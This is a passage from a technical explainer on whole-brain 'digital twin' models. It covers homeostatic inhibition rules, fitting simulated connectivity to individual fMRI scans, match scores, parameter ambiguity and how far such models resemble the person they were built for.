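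Mindlin and colleagues also made different regions adapt at different speeds. Some regions then produced slow waves while others stayed in the wake-like state, a combination that IFISC calls "chimeric-like". Something similar may happen in sleepwalking, when some parts of the brain seem asleep and others awake. IFISC says the model makes it possible to simulate such conditions for the first time.

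The model can produce this mixture, but this is weak evidence that sleepwalking comes from differences in inhibitory plasticity. Other models produce slow waves because neurons become harder to excite after firing, and the population alternates between active and silent periods. *Spatially structured heterogeneity shapes large-scale cortical dynamics* examines regional differences in this adaptation, using a map of receptors for the chemical acetylcholine. Regions synchronised more easily with the real map than when all regions were identical, and randomised maps did not have the same effects. Testing the HDMF's explanation would similarly require measuring how fast inhibition adapts in each region.

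### The 2014 model

Self-regulating whole-brain models have existed for more than a decade. In *Local inhibitory plasticity tunes global brain dynamics* (2014), Hellyer, Jachs and colleagues simulated 66 cortical regions using the Wilson–Cowan equations, an older and simpler description of excitatory and inhibitory populations. They averaged the table of connections over five healthy people and included the delays that the standard DMF leaves out. Their self-regulation rule has the same form as the one above.

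When the researchers made the links too strong, excitation started above the target, and the rule quickly strengthened inhibition until activity came down. When they made the links too weak, excitation started below the target, and the rule weakened inhibition. Without the rule, the model stopped working once the coupling strength exceeded about 5, because every region was stuck at maximum activity. With the rule, the researchers found no such breakdown at any setting they tested.

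The rule also made the activity more consistent across different levels of coupling and noise. Hellyer and colleagues measured each region's fluctuation as the standard deviation of its activity divided by the mean. Without the rule, this ratio averaged 0.17 and varied greatly with the coupling and noise. With the rule, it averaged 1 and varied much less.

Activity in this model runs from 0 to 0.5. A target activity of about 0.1 produced bursts whose sizes came closest to a power law, a pattern some researchers consider a sign of healthy brain dynamics. The rule failed for targets above 0.2 because inhibition had reached zero and could not fall further.

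The researchers then compared the model with averaged functional connectivity from the same five people. Without the rule, it fitted well only in a small range of settings with weak coupling. With the rule, it fitted about as well or better over most of the range. The best fit was similar to that of earlier models, so the rule mainly made good settings easier to find. IFISC similarly describes the HDMF as fitting equally well and working under more conditions.

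Hellyer and colleagues let inhibition settle, then froze it before measuring activity. In the HDMF, the rule instead keeps adjusting inhibition throughout the simulation, so the model can respond to a drug introduced halfway through, and the speed of adaptation can shape its activity.

### The May 2026 model

Herzog and Ibáñez also helped develop a model that simulates both electrical recordings and functional MRI (Coronel-Oliveros, Lehue and colleagues, 2026, *A multi-frequency whole-brain neural mass model with homeostatic feedback inhibition*). It builds on the Jansen–Rit model and gives each region two subpopulations, one producing rhythms near 10 Hz and the other near 45 Hz. These oscillation frequencies are separate from the average number of spikes per second, which the rule regulates.

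Jansen–Rit models are also prone to runaway excitation. When a region receives too much input, its response levels off at the maximum and its oscillations stop, leaving little variation to correlate with other regions. Stasinski, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *Homeodynamic feedback inhibition control in whole-brain simulations*, attribute the problem to very unequal link strengths. To counter it, they added a plasticity rule to the version of the model in The Virtual Brain, a widely used simulation program.

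The rule of Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues is

τ dC_4/dt = r_inh (r_pyr − ρ)(C_4/C − c_min).

C_4 is the strength of inhibition, and r_pyr is the firing rate of the pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. C is a constant that sets the scale of connections within a region. The target ρ is normally 2.5 Hz, and the time constant τ is 2 seconds. The last bracket shrinks as inhibition approaches its lower limit, so the strength levels off instead of falling to zero as it did in the 2014 model.

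The researchers first fitted the model to averaged electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 45 healthy people with a mean age of 71. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They scored the match between real and simulated connectivity on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best model without the rule scored 0.14 on average across the frequency bands, and the best model with it scored 0.56.

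The model without the rule used only the 10 Hz subpopulation, while the model with it used both, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the rule and how much from the mixture. The rule did make the mixture usable, since an even mixture without it had produced almost no correlated activity.

They then used simultaneous EEG and functional MRI recordings from 15 people who were awake for part of the session and in deep sleep for another. They tested 1,681 combinations of the target rate and the global coupling (K). Quite different combinations fitted the functional MRI data equally well, so they first excluded any that failed to reproduce the relative strengths of the EEG rhythms.

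| State | Global coupling, K | Target rate | Correlation with real functional connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 1.44 | 2.56 Hz | 0.45 |
| Deep sleep | 0.52 | 2.1 Hz | 0.38 |

The lower target in deep sleep agrees with evidence that neurons become less excitable in that state. But with correlations of 0.45 and 0.38, the simulated tables account for only about 20% and 14% of the variation in the real ones. The researchers also kept the external input constant, and they acknowledge that changing it can slow the rhythms too. A lower target is a workable explanation of deep sleep, but other explanations remain possible.

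In this model, a region's inhibition rose almost linearly with the total strength of its links, as the FastDMF formula predicts for the DMF. The slope changed with the global coupling and the mixture of subpopulations, so a formula tuned for one setting would be wrong for another. By contrast, Hellyer and colleagues had found that inhibition eventually matched how densely a region's neighbours were connected to one another better than it matched the strength of the region's own links.

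The two 2026 models differ in how much adaptation speed matters. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues varied τ from 0.01 to 50 seconds and found that it changed how long inhibition took to settle but not the model's rhythms. *Multi-modal and multi-model interrogation of large-scale functional brain networks* likewise reports that in a Wilson–Cowan model with a time constant of 2.5 seconds, inhibition reaches nearly the same strength at any speed, as long as adaptation is much slower than the oscillations. In the HDMF, by contrast, speed changes the kind of activity that appears. This is probably because Jansen–Rit regions oscillate by themselves, while a DMF region at rest does not and may need the changing inhibition to produce waves.

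This makes the time scale a bigger problem for the HDMF. According to *Multiscale effects of excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis in lesioned cortical networks*, real homeostatic plasticity takes hours to days, or even weeks in primates. Speeding it up to save computing time is harmless if only the final strength of inhibition matters. But if the slow waves depend on the speed, researchers need a biological process that is equally fast, because plasticity that takes days can't produce waves that last about a second.

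### What the rule can hide

After the rule has responded to the simulated drug, the region fires at 3 Hz, as it did before, so comparing firing rates would show no effect. The only lasting sign of the drug is that J_i is 1.26 instead of 1. Someone who looked at J_i alone might conclude that the drug acts on inhibition, even though it added excitation.

Giving every twin the same target rate could also hide the effects of a disease. Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues suggest that in dementia, neurons may be overexcitable before symptoms appear and underexcitable later. With a shared target rate, neither stage could change a twin's average firing much, so the fitting procedure would have to reproduce the patient's scan by changing something else, such as global coupling or noise.

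J_i may not reveal the imbalance either. If a patient has lost a third of the inhibitory neurons in one region, the fitted model doesn't contain that loss. It starts with a normal region, and the rule strengthens inhibition until excitatory firing reaches the target. In the FastDMF formula, J_i depends only on α, G and the total strength of the region's links. Two twins with the same table of connections, target and constants can therefore differ in J_i only if they differ in G. In that case, stronger coupling and stronger inhibition in one group would be a single finding.

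Levelling out activity can still be a reasonable choice. *Homeostatic plasticity and emergence of functional networks in a whole-brain model* (2018) describes a simpler method, which rescales the links so that every region receives the same total input. This made activity nearly constant across regions and improved the match with real data. Hellyer and colleagues propose that inhibitory plasticity could explain why many functional networks in real brains look surprisingly intact after a stroke. If so, a model without this plasticity would exaggerate the effects of damage.

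A disease that damages regulation is harder to model, because an HDMF region's regulatory rule always works unless researchers deliberately weaken it. Real brains also regulate activity in more than one way. In *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest*, Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2025) could reproduce real connectivity and dynamics in their model only by combining several mechanisms, including one that adjusts how readily neurons fire.

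In an HDMF, researchers can vary global coupling, the table of connections, the size of the noise, the target rate and the speed of adaptation from person to person, and can set the last two separately for each region. The simulation then determines the strength of inhibition, the variability of firing and the correlations between regions. Average excitatory firing is much more constrained, because it can move away from the target only through fluctuations or if inhibition reaches a limit.

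This affects how to interpret the twin study's estimates of neural activity in each person's brain. IFISC doesn't specify whether all the twins have the same target rate. If they do, differences in their average excitatory firing should be small and come mostly from how strongly the activity fluctuates. Large differences would mean that the target, or something with a similar effect, also varied between people.

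## Fitting the model to one person's scan

Vázquez reports that the digital twin study's team adjusted each model until its virtual MRI signals closely matched the patterns in the participant's resting-state recording. Neither Vázquez nor IFISC reports which parameters the team adjusted, how it measured the match or how close the match had to be.

Earlier work by members of the team shows how such fits usually proceed. The FastDMF paper by Herzog and colleagues describes the search. In *Biophysical models applied to dementia patients*, Moguilner, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used the same software to fit the standard DMF to scans of 414 people. Of these, 157 were healthy, 139 had Alzheimer's disease and 118 had the form of frontotemporal degeneration that first changes behaviour.

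### From images to a table

Ten minutes of scanning at one image every two seconds gives 300 images, each divided into tens of thousands of small cubes. Software first aligns the images, because a head movement of a few millimetres shifts tissue from one cube into the next. Researchers then subtract the scanner's slow drift and, as far as they can, the effects of breathing and heartbeat.

Some effects of movement remain in the data even after this cleaning, and they can create correlations that don't come from neural activity. People with dementia often find it hard to lie still, so movement may partly explain a difference between patients and healthy participants. Vázquez reports that the twin study's main results held after the team accounted for scanner and data quality, which reduces this concern if the team's measure of quality captures movement well.

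Next, software aligns the brain with an atlas and averages the signals from the cubes within each region. Herzog et al. and Moguilner et al. both used the Automated Anatomical Labelling atlas for their 90-region models. In a brain that has shrunk, some cubes near a region's edge contain fluid instead of tissue, which weakens the average signal. Correlating every pair of the 90 averaged signals gives the table of 4,005 values that the model has to match.

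Each of these values is an estimate. If researchers keep only cycles of 10 to 100 seconds, ten minutes of data contain about 108 independent samples per region (twice the 600 seconds of scanning, times the 0.09 Hz width of the frequency band). The standard error of a correlation of 0.3 is then (1 − 0.3²)/√108, or about 0.09. One scan may well show 0.2 and the next 0.4, even if nothing in the brain has changed. A model that reproduced a single scan exactly would also reproduce this random error.

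### Simulate, compare, adjust

Researchers choose trial values for the free parameters and run the model, often for about as long as the scan lasted. Herzog and colleagues discard the first 10 seconds, when the simulated activity is still settling. The blood-flow equations convert the remaining activity into BOLD signals. Researchers correlate these signals to produce a simulated table, score how closely it matches the real one, then choose new values and run the model again.

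They compare tables rather than the signals themselves because the model's noise is random. Even a perfect model of a resting brain would not show the signal rising in the same region at the same second as the scan.

The result depends on which parameters the researchers leave free. Moguilner and colleagues fixed global coupling at 2.5 and fitted a single number, s, which links inhibition to the loss of brain tissue:

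J_i = J_i⁰ (1 + s A_i).

J_i⁰ is the inhibition that keeps region i firing at 3 to 4 Hz. A_i measures tissue loss in that region, in standard deviations from the healthy average. If s is −0.1, a region with an A_i of 2 has 20% less inhibition than normal.

Each model was fitted to one person's table of functional connectivity, but its tissue scores were averages for each disease in each of two samples, one from Latin America and one from high-income countries. All the models also shared one table of fibres. The models of two patients with the same disease in the same sample could therefore differ only in s. The researchers repeated each fit 100 times and averaged the results, because random noise makes each search end at a slightly different value.

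### Scoring the match

Write e_k for the real correlation of the kth pair of regions, m_k for the simulated one and K for the number of pairs. Bars mark averages over all pairs. Two common scores are the correlation between the tables,

r = Σ(e_k − ē)(m_k − m̄) / √[Σ(e_k − ē)² Σ(m_k − m̄)²],

and the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/K) Σ(e_k − m_k)².

Three regions form three pairs. Suppose the scan gives correlations of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for these pairs. Simulation A gives 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1, while simulation B gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

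The real values differ from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and simulation A's values differ from their own average by 0.15, 0 and −0.15. The products of these differences add up to 0.09. The squares add up to 0.18 for the real values and 0.045 for the simulation. Dividing 0.09 by the square root of 0.18 × 0.045, which is also 0.09, gives an r of exactly 1. But simulation A is off by 0.3 on the first pair and 0.15 on the second, so its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.0225 + 0)/3, or about 0.038.

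Moguilner and colleagues used a third score, the structural similarity index:

SSIM = [(2μ_e μ_m + 0.01) / (μ_e² + μ_m² + 0.01)] × [(2σ_e σ_m + 0.03) / (σ_e² + σ_m² + 0.03)] × [(σ_em + 0.015) / (σ_e σ_m + 0.015)].

Here μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation and σ_em the covariance of the real and simulated values. The first factor compares the average level of the two tables, the second compares their spread and the third compares their pattern. The researchers calculate these quantities within parts of the table, but three values are few enough to treat together.

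| Score | Perfect match | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| Structural similarity | 1 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Simulation A does better on correlation and worse on the other two scores. Its pattern is right but too weak, roughly what a model with too little coupling would produce. Two research groups could therefore fit the same model to the same scan and report different values of G only because they scored the match differently. Ziaeemehr, Woodman and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit*, warn that estimates depend heavily on the chosen score.

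Moguilner and colleagues measure the distance between model and scan as 1 − SSIM, which is 0 for a perfect match. Their averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.65 across the patient groups. They call values around 0.6 good because similar models in earlier publications did about as well, so the standard is largely a matter of convention. When they shuffled the tissue scores among the regions, the distance rose to 0.79, so the real scores clearly improved the fit. But at a distance of 0.6, the model still differs a lot from the scan.

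### Matching how connectivity changes

A single table averages the correlations over the whole scan, though they may strengthen and weaken during it. To capture these changes, researchers divide the scan into overlapping windows and calculate a table for each. They then correlate each table with every other. With 60-second windows starting every 30 seconds, a ten-minute scan has 19 windows and 171 pairs of windows. A high value means that the brain showed a similar pattern in both windows. Researchers call the full set of values functional connectivity dynamics.

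The usual score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the real and simulated values,

D = max_x |F_e(x) − F_m(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of values that are no higher than x. If 50% of the real values and 65% of the simulated ones are below 0.4, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, then D is 0.15. Herzog and colleagues reached about 0.15 with both 90 and 1,000 regions.

This score does not depend on which regions are involved. Swapping the labels of the simulated regions would rearrange every window's table in the same way and leave D unchanged. A model could therefore switch between patterns at a realistic rate but have the patterns in the wrong regions. Herzog and colleagues checked for this and found that their fitted model also captured ordinary functional connectivity well, which the search had not used.

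They also ran the model 96 times at its best settings, with different random starts, and compared each run's distance from the volunteers' group data with that of individual volunteers. With 90 regions, the runs and the volunteers were about equally far from the group's connectivity dynamics. For ordinary functional connectivity, the difference was small but statistically significant. The model's output was therefore plausible for a member of the group, but the researchers had fitted the model to pooled data, so this is weak evidence of how well it can match one person.

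### What 430 simulations allow

The twin study ran an average of about 430 simulations per person. That is enough to try about 430 values of one free parameter, or a grid of 20 values by 20 for two, which takes 400 simulations. With four parameters, it allows only four values of each. If all 90 regions had their own free inhibition strength, trying just two values of each would take 2⁹⁰ simulations, or about 10²⁷.

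Noise makes the budget of runs tighter. Suppose that repeated runs at the same setting give scores with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that one setting is truly better than another by 0.01. Averaging ten runs per setting would reduce the standard deviation of each average to about 0.01, which is still as large as the difference, and would leave only enough runs to try 43 settings.

FastDMF searches using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth surface to all the scores so far and estimates its uncertainty, which is larger where there have been few trials. The method runs the next trial where the surface predicts a good (low) score or where the uncertainty is large. The surface combines scores from neighbouring trials, so much of the noise averages out without repeated runs at each setting. Herzog and colleagues take the lowest point of the surface as their result, because the best single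 run may have scored well thanks to a lucky random start.

With two free parameters, their search settled after about 150 simulations for 90 regions and about 300 for 1,000 regions. A budget of 430 simulations would cover the 90-region search and leave 280 for reruns or a second search, though fitting one person's scan may take more simulations than fitting pooled data. Moguilner and colleagues repeated their search 100 times. Doing the same for each person within this budget would leave only four simulations per search.

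Even if the surface is smooth, 430 scores can't determine its shape over 90 free parameters. A quadratic, the simplest curved surface, has 6 coefficients for two parameters but 4,186 for 90. Some methods use the mismatch in each region to correct that region's own parameter, so each simulation gives many corrections instead of one score. But if the twin team used an ordinary search, each twin has only a few personal parameters, and most of the differences between its regions would come from the fibre table and the self-regulation rule.

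### Two explanations for one table

More simulations don't help if different settings produce the same functional connectivity. A simplified model of two linked regions shows how this can happen. Let x_1 and x_2 be small departures from the resting level of activity:

dx_1/dt = −a x_1 + c x_2 + noise

dx_2/dt = −a x_2 + c x_1 + noise.

The coupling between the regions is c, and a is how quickly each region would return to rest on its own. Stronger inhibition makes a larger. If the noise in the two regions is independent and equally strong, the sum x_1 + x_2 fades at the rate a − c and the difference x_1 − x_2 at the rate a + c. Their variances are inversely proportional to these rates, so the correlation between the regions is

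r = [1/(a − c) − 1/(a + c)] / [1/(a − c) + 1/(a + c)] = c/a.

Suppose a healthy person has a = 1 and c = 0.4, which gives a correlation of 0.4, and a patient's scan shows 0.5. The patient's coupling may have risen to 0.5, or it may be unchanged while weaker inhibition has lowered a to 0.8, since 0.4/0.8 is also 0.5. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. Adding regions doesn't help in this simplified model, because if they all have the same a and the links are equally strong in both directions, the whole table of correlations depends only on the ratio of coupling to a.

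Other features of the signal could distinguish the two explanations. With weaker inhibition, the fluctuations have 25% more variance than with stronger coupling, and shared fluctuations last 25% longer. But MRI signal units are arbitrary and vary between scanners, and weaker noise in the model could cancel the extra variance. Blood vessels also blur differences in the speed of the fluctuations.

The full model has more constraints. In *Sensitivity analysis enlightens effects of connectivity in a Neural Mass Model*, Vallet, Blanco and colleagues (2026) set inhibition in a version of the DMF so that each region has a resting rate of 3 Hz. Coupling and inhibition then rise together, as in the HDMF. This makes the search easier but assumes that the patient's brain keeps the same balance.

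Even with such a constraint, several settings may fit about equally well. Herzog and colleagues mapped the model's fit across combinations of G and α, which sets how much extra inhibition comes with coupling. They compared the model with scans of 1,000 people on turbulence, a measure of how local synchrony varies, and found a region of combinations that gave realistic values. This region overlapped with the best 10% of fits to connectivity dynamics in a different dataset. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the model generalises. But having so many good fits makes it harder to infer one person's biology from the parameters, because a small change in the data could move the best fit a long way within that region.

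Fixing a parameter gives a definite answer but doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the two-region model, someone who fixes c must interpret every change in correlation as a change in a. Moguilner and colleagues fixed G, and their fits suggested weaker inhibition in dementia. If they had fixed inhibition and fitted G instead, they might have reported altered coupling. They justify their choice with evidence from animal studies and from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, so the case for lost inhibition depends on that evidence as well as on the fit.

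With 6,986 people, random errors in the fitted values should largely cancel in group averages. But averaging would not remove errors caused by holding the wrong parameter constant, because they would affect everyone with the same disease in much the same way.

### A range of values instead of one

Bayesian inference can show this ambiguity because it estimates how plausible each combination of parameters is. Bayesian optimisation, despite the similar name, normally gives a single best setting. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (Hashemi, Depannemaecker and colleagues, 2026) lists Bayesian inference as a stage in building a twin, after the anatomical links, the model and the simulation.

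Bayes' theorem states that

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x),

where θ stands for the parameters and x for the data. The prior, p(θ), is how plausible each setting was before the scan. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is how probable the scan would be with that setting. Together they give the posterior, p(θ | x), which is how plausible each setting is after the scan.

Researchers can't in practice calculate the likelihood for a noisy model with 90 linked regions. Simulation-based inference avoids this calculation. In the version Ziaeemehr and colleagues built, researchers draw many random settings from the prior, simulate a scan with each, and reduce each simulated scan to a few informative features, such as its functional connectivity. A neural network learns from these examples which settings tend to go with which features. Given the features of a real scan, the network returns a posterior within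 seconds.

In the two-region example, the posterior for a correlation of 0.5 would be a narrow ridge along the line c = a/2. If the prior allowed a to range from 0.5 to 1.5, c could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The posterior would therefore show that the scan determines the ratio well but the coupling poorly. A search for a single best value would return only one point on the ridge, without showing how far the ridge extends.

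Ziaeemehr and colleagues tested their software on simulated data, for which they knew the correct parameters. In a Wilson–Cowan model, they estimated 89 parameters: the external input to each of 88 regions and one global coupling. After 250,000 simulations and about two hours of training, the neural network recovered the values accurately. When coupling was the only unknown, 300 simulations were enough for most models. The exception was the Jansen–Rit model, in which coupling hardly changed the frequency of the activity, so the data contained little information about coupling.

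Such a test shows whether a method can recover parameters when the model is correct, but not whether a real brain works like the model. If the equations omit something important, such as stiffening blood vessels, the posterior may be narrow and centred on the wrong value. The 89-parameter test also used simulated electrical activity, which retains far more timing detail than the BOLD signal.

### Whose fibres?

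Twin builders can base each model on the person's own fibre connections or use one table of connections for everyone. *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins*, an introduction from EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, describes a twin as combining a person's own structural and functional data. *Computational modelling reveals neurobiological contributions to static and dynamic functional connectivity patterns* takes this approach with 200 healthy people, using a model closely related to the DMF. Moguilner and colleagues used a shared table.

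Neither Ibáñez nor IFISC says directly which approach the twin study took. According to Vázquez, Ibáñez told EFE that the models are personalised from a functional MRI scan, which may mean that only the functional data were individual.

The meaning of 430 simulations per person depends on whether the twins share a fibre table. If they share it and every other fixed setting, a simulation with given parameters is the same for everyone, so researchers can compare it with all 6,986 scans. The three million simulations would then form one shared set, 12 times as large as the one Ziaeemehr and colleagues used for 89 parameters. If each twin has its own table, each person needs separate simulations, or the neural network must also learn how the fibres affect the results.

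Whether the model uses the patient's own fibre table or a shared one also affects the meaning of G, which scales the whole table. If a patient's fibres have all weakened by 20%, a model with the patient's own table can represent the loss there and leave G unchanged, whereas a model with a shared table can represent it only by lowering G by 20%. Healthy fibres with weaker synapses at their ends could produce the same lower G.

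Damage is rarely so even. Frontotemporal degeneration, for example, weakens some links much more than others. No single value of G can reproduce that pattern, so other parameters may shift to compensate. A shared table from young adults would cause a similar problem in a study of ageing. It would fit older participants less well, so part of any trend in G with age could come from the table.

Individual tables, however, require a good diffusion scan from every participant, and tracing errors differ between scanners and may grow as tissue deteriorates. Researchers also often rescale each table to a standard total or maximum, which removes overall differences in fibre strength between people. The fit can then capture those differences only through G, as with a shared table.

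## How far the models deserve the name of twin

To deserve the name of twin, a model should resemble the person it was built for more than it resembles a stranger. A close fit to that person's scan isn't enough to show this. Human brains share most of their organisation, so a model that captured only what everyone has in common would still fit each scan fairly well. The model should also match facts about the person that researchers did not use to fit it, and it should predict how the person will change.

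A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it might match the scan of the person it represents better than anyone else's because of a quirk unrelated to health, or it might forecast memory loss quite well from features that thousands of people share.

### Own scan or a stranger's

Researchers can check for resemblance by comparing each person's simulated functional connectivity with the real functional connectivity of everyone in the sample. Trinity College Dublin's release and the agency reports don't mention such a comparison for the 6,986 twins. But *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* (Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues, 2026) reports one for models of 100 healthy people with an average age of 29, and for macaques and mice.

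Their models are simpler than the HDMF. Each region is a single oscillator, without separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons:

dx_n/dt = (a − x_n² − y_n²) x_n − ω_n y_n + Σ_p W_np (x_p − x_n) + noise.

x_n is the BOLD signal of region n. A second variable, y_n, follows a matching equation, and the two oscillate together at a frequency that depends on ω_n. The researchers took the frequencies from real scans and set a to −0.02. At that value, each oscillation slowly fades and noise starts new ones. W_np is the strength of the link from region p to region n.

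Moguilner and colleagues had fitted one number per person. Luppi and colleagues instead adjusted every link separately. For humans they started from the person's own fibre table, and for animals from a table for the species. After each simulation, they changed each link by

ΔW_np = ε (r_real − r_sim) + ε′ (l_real − l_sim),

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two regions and l is the correlation between one region's signal and the other's signal one image later. If the real correlation is 0.5 and the simulated one is 0.3, the first term strengthens the link by 0.00004, since ε is 0.0002. The researchers repeated this until the fit stopped improving.

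Only links that appeared in the fibre table could change in strength. With 100 regions and about 20 to 25% of the possible links present, each person's model still had roughly 2,000 to 2,500 adjustable strengths.

In the usual version of this model, no link between regions can have a negative strength, so a rise in one region's activity can only raise activity in the regions it influences. Luppi and colleagues call such links cooperative. They compared this version with one that also allowed negative links, which they call competitive because a rise in one region's activity lowers the other's. The fitting procedure, not the researchers, determined which links were negative, and these made up about 25% of links in humans, 38% in macaques and 28% in mice.

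Their measure of how personal a model is, differential identifiability, is

I_diff = I_self − I_others.

I_self is the average correlation between each person's simulated table and that person's real one. I_others is the average over all the mismatched pairs. The following invented example has three people.

| | Anna's scan | Ben's scan | Carla's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
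| Ben's model | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Carla's model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The three matched values average 0.50 and the six mismatched ones 0.35, so I_diff is 0.15. Yet Carla's model fits Anna's scan better than Carla's own. I_diff compares averages, so it can be positive even when a model fits someone else's scan better than that of the person it was built for.

Luppi and colleagues found the following averages.

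| | Fit to own scan, cooperative links only | Fit to own scan, with competition | I_diff, cooperative links only | I_diff, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Macaques | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Mice | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Subtracting I_diff from a model's fit to its own person gives its average correlation with other people. For humans, the cooperative model had a correlation of 0.51 with its own person and about 0.35 with other people, so about two thirds of its fit was not specific to that person. For the model with competition, the figures were 0.74 and about 0.43.

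The animal models were at least as specific to the individual as the human ones, although all the animals of a species shared one table of fibre connections. Comparisons between species are rough because the scans differ, but this result suggests that a model can be quite specific to an individual without that individual's own table, as long as researchers fit the links one by one.

### Is the improvement real?

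Luppi and colleagues tested whether a model with thousands of adjustable link strengths could seem personal only because it fits the random errors in one scan. They fitted each model to the first half of a scan and compared the result with the second half. The models still matched their own person better than other people, and the competitive version kept its advantage. When they fitted each half separately, the two sets of link strengths had an average correlation above 0.80 in humans.

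They also simulated scans from known link strengths and tried to recover those strengths. For most individuals, the recovered and true values correlated at about 0.85 or higher. This is encouraging evidence that link strengths can be identified from scans, but the model itself generated these scans, so its equations were correct by construction.

The signs of the links clearly matter in this model, and negative values probably did not help just by giving it more freedom. The cooperative version still fit worse when the researchers doubled its maximum link strength, and when they gave it about twice as many links as the competitive version. The fit also became much worse when they made every negative link in the fitted competitive models positive.

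The split-half test uses two halves of the same scan, which share the person's mood, tiredness and head position, and perhaps a habit of moving the head. A scan from another month would be a harder test and would show better whether the model has captured something lasting. The 100 people were also young and healthy, so the study can't show how specific such models are in old age or dementia.

### Does the criticism apply to the digital twins?

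Luppi and colleagues list mean-field models, including the DMF, among those that assume cooperative links. The DMF's fibre table contains no negative values, and a signal from another region always adds excitatory current. If the HDMF has the same problem, the digital twins may reproduce much of what brains have in common but too little of how individuals differ.

Herzog and Ibáñez could reply that the HDMF can produce competition in another way. Luppi and colleagues stress that a competitive link in their model could represent something other than an inhibitory nerve fibre, such as long-range excitation of local inhibitory neurons, signal delays, blood-flow effects, or homeostatic regulation, which the HDMF includes.

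If region A excites region B for a while and then quietens down, B briefly falls below its target rate, just as a region does when researchers remove a simulated drug. While A stays active, the rule only cancels A's effect on B, whereas a competitive link would push B's average rate below the target. Self-regulation can therefore briefly imitate competition but probably can't replace it. IFISC's report that the HDMF fits functional connectivity as accurately as the standard DMF also suggests this, because the HDMF should fit better if the rule supplied the missing competition.

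The number of personal parameters may matter even more. The cooperative models in the competition study had thousands of adjustable strengths per person and still reached a margin of only 0.16. If the digital twins share one fibre table and differ in only two or three parameters, two people with the same fitted values have the same twin, apart from random noise. Individual fibre tables would make the twins more distinct. Luppi and colleagues tested only oscillators, though, so their numbers may not carry over to a model with firing rates and receptors.

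The parameters don't have to be unique to each person for the study to compare groups. Thousands of people are 170 centimetres tall, so height alone can't identify anyone, but researchers can measure it accurately and compare its average between countries.

Even unreliable measurements can reveal a difference between large groups. Suppose that the true values of a parameter differ between patients and healthy people by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that three quarters of the variance in the fitted values is error. The error doubles the standard deviation, so the observed difference shrinks to 0.15 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1000), or about 0.045, so the observed difference would still be more than three times its standard error.

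The same values would be of very little use for assessing one patient. If the parameter tends to be higher in patients, a randomly chosen patient would have a higher fitted value than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 54% of the time.

This reply works only if the errors are similar in both groups, which may not be true of errors from head movement. Repeat scans of a few hundred participants would show how much of the variation is error, and whether patients' scans contain more of it. The reply also weakens the case for calling the models twins, because if their main use is to compare averages, "personalised model" describes them better.

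### Agreement with grey matter

Trinity College Dublin's release reports that a region's excitability in the models correlates with its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons. This is the twin study's main evidence that the models match something other than the signals they reproduce. Grey matter volume is measured with a structural scan, which shows tissue rather than activity, so a model could fit the BOLD signal well without this correlation. The check is independent only if the team didn't use grey matter to fit the models. The earlier dementia models used tissue loss as an input.

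The meaning of the correlation depends on whether it compares regions or people. If it compares regions, anatomy alone could make modelled excitability follow volume, even in a model that nobody had fitted to a person. A larger region gives tracing software more places where fibres can end, so it usually has a larger total in the fibre table. The HDMF responds to strong links by strengthening local inhibition, which changes how readily a region's neurons fire. The team could test this explanation by giving every twin the same parameters and checking whether the correlation disappears.

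If the correlation between excitability and grey matter compares people, age could explain it. Grey matter shrinks over adult life, and the participants were 18 to 100 years old, so anything else that changes steadily with age will correlate with grey matter. If excitability had a correlation of −0.5 with age, and grey matter a correlation of −0.7, the two would have a correlation of 0.35 with each other (−0.5 × −0.7) even if they were unrelated among people of the same age. Shrinkage also mixes fluid into the signal from a region, which could alter the fitted parameters without any change in how the remaining neurons behave.

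A more convincing test would be whether a twin's excitability matches its own person's grey matter better than it matches the grey matter of someone else of the same age, sex and diagnosis. This would test both whether the twin agrees with independent data and whether it resembles that particular person.

The competition study offers similar evidence at the level of groups. Competitive links mostly joined regions with opposite profiles of cell types, gene activity and receptors, although the models had not been fitted to any of these data. Luppi and colleagues also compared each moment of simulated activity with 123 maps of the regions involved in functions such as attention and memory, drawn from more than 14,000 published studies. The average best match rose from 0.29 to 0.35 when the models allowed competition, closer to the level in real brains. This suggests that the models capture something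 about brains in general, but it doesn't show that a particular model captures the person it was built to represent.

Research on mice has gone much further. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a digital twin of one mouse's visual cortex that predicted the locations and types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's visual cortex, a different method from recording activity. Researchers can't do this with living people because the microscopy requires slicing the tissue, and a 90-region model contains no single neurons to check. Still, the mouse study provides much stronger independent evidence for a twin than a correlation with grey matter volume does.

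### Keeping up with the original

In engineering, a digital twin usually stays connected to the object it represents. Sensors in a wind turbine, for example, may report vibration and temperature every few seconds. The model predicts the next reading, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate of how worn the bearings are. The operator can use the model to decide when to replace the bearings, and readings from the new ones go back into the model.

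The correction often has the form

new estimate = prediction + K (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R).

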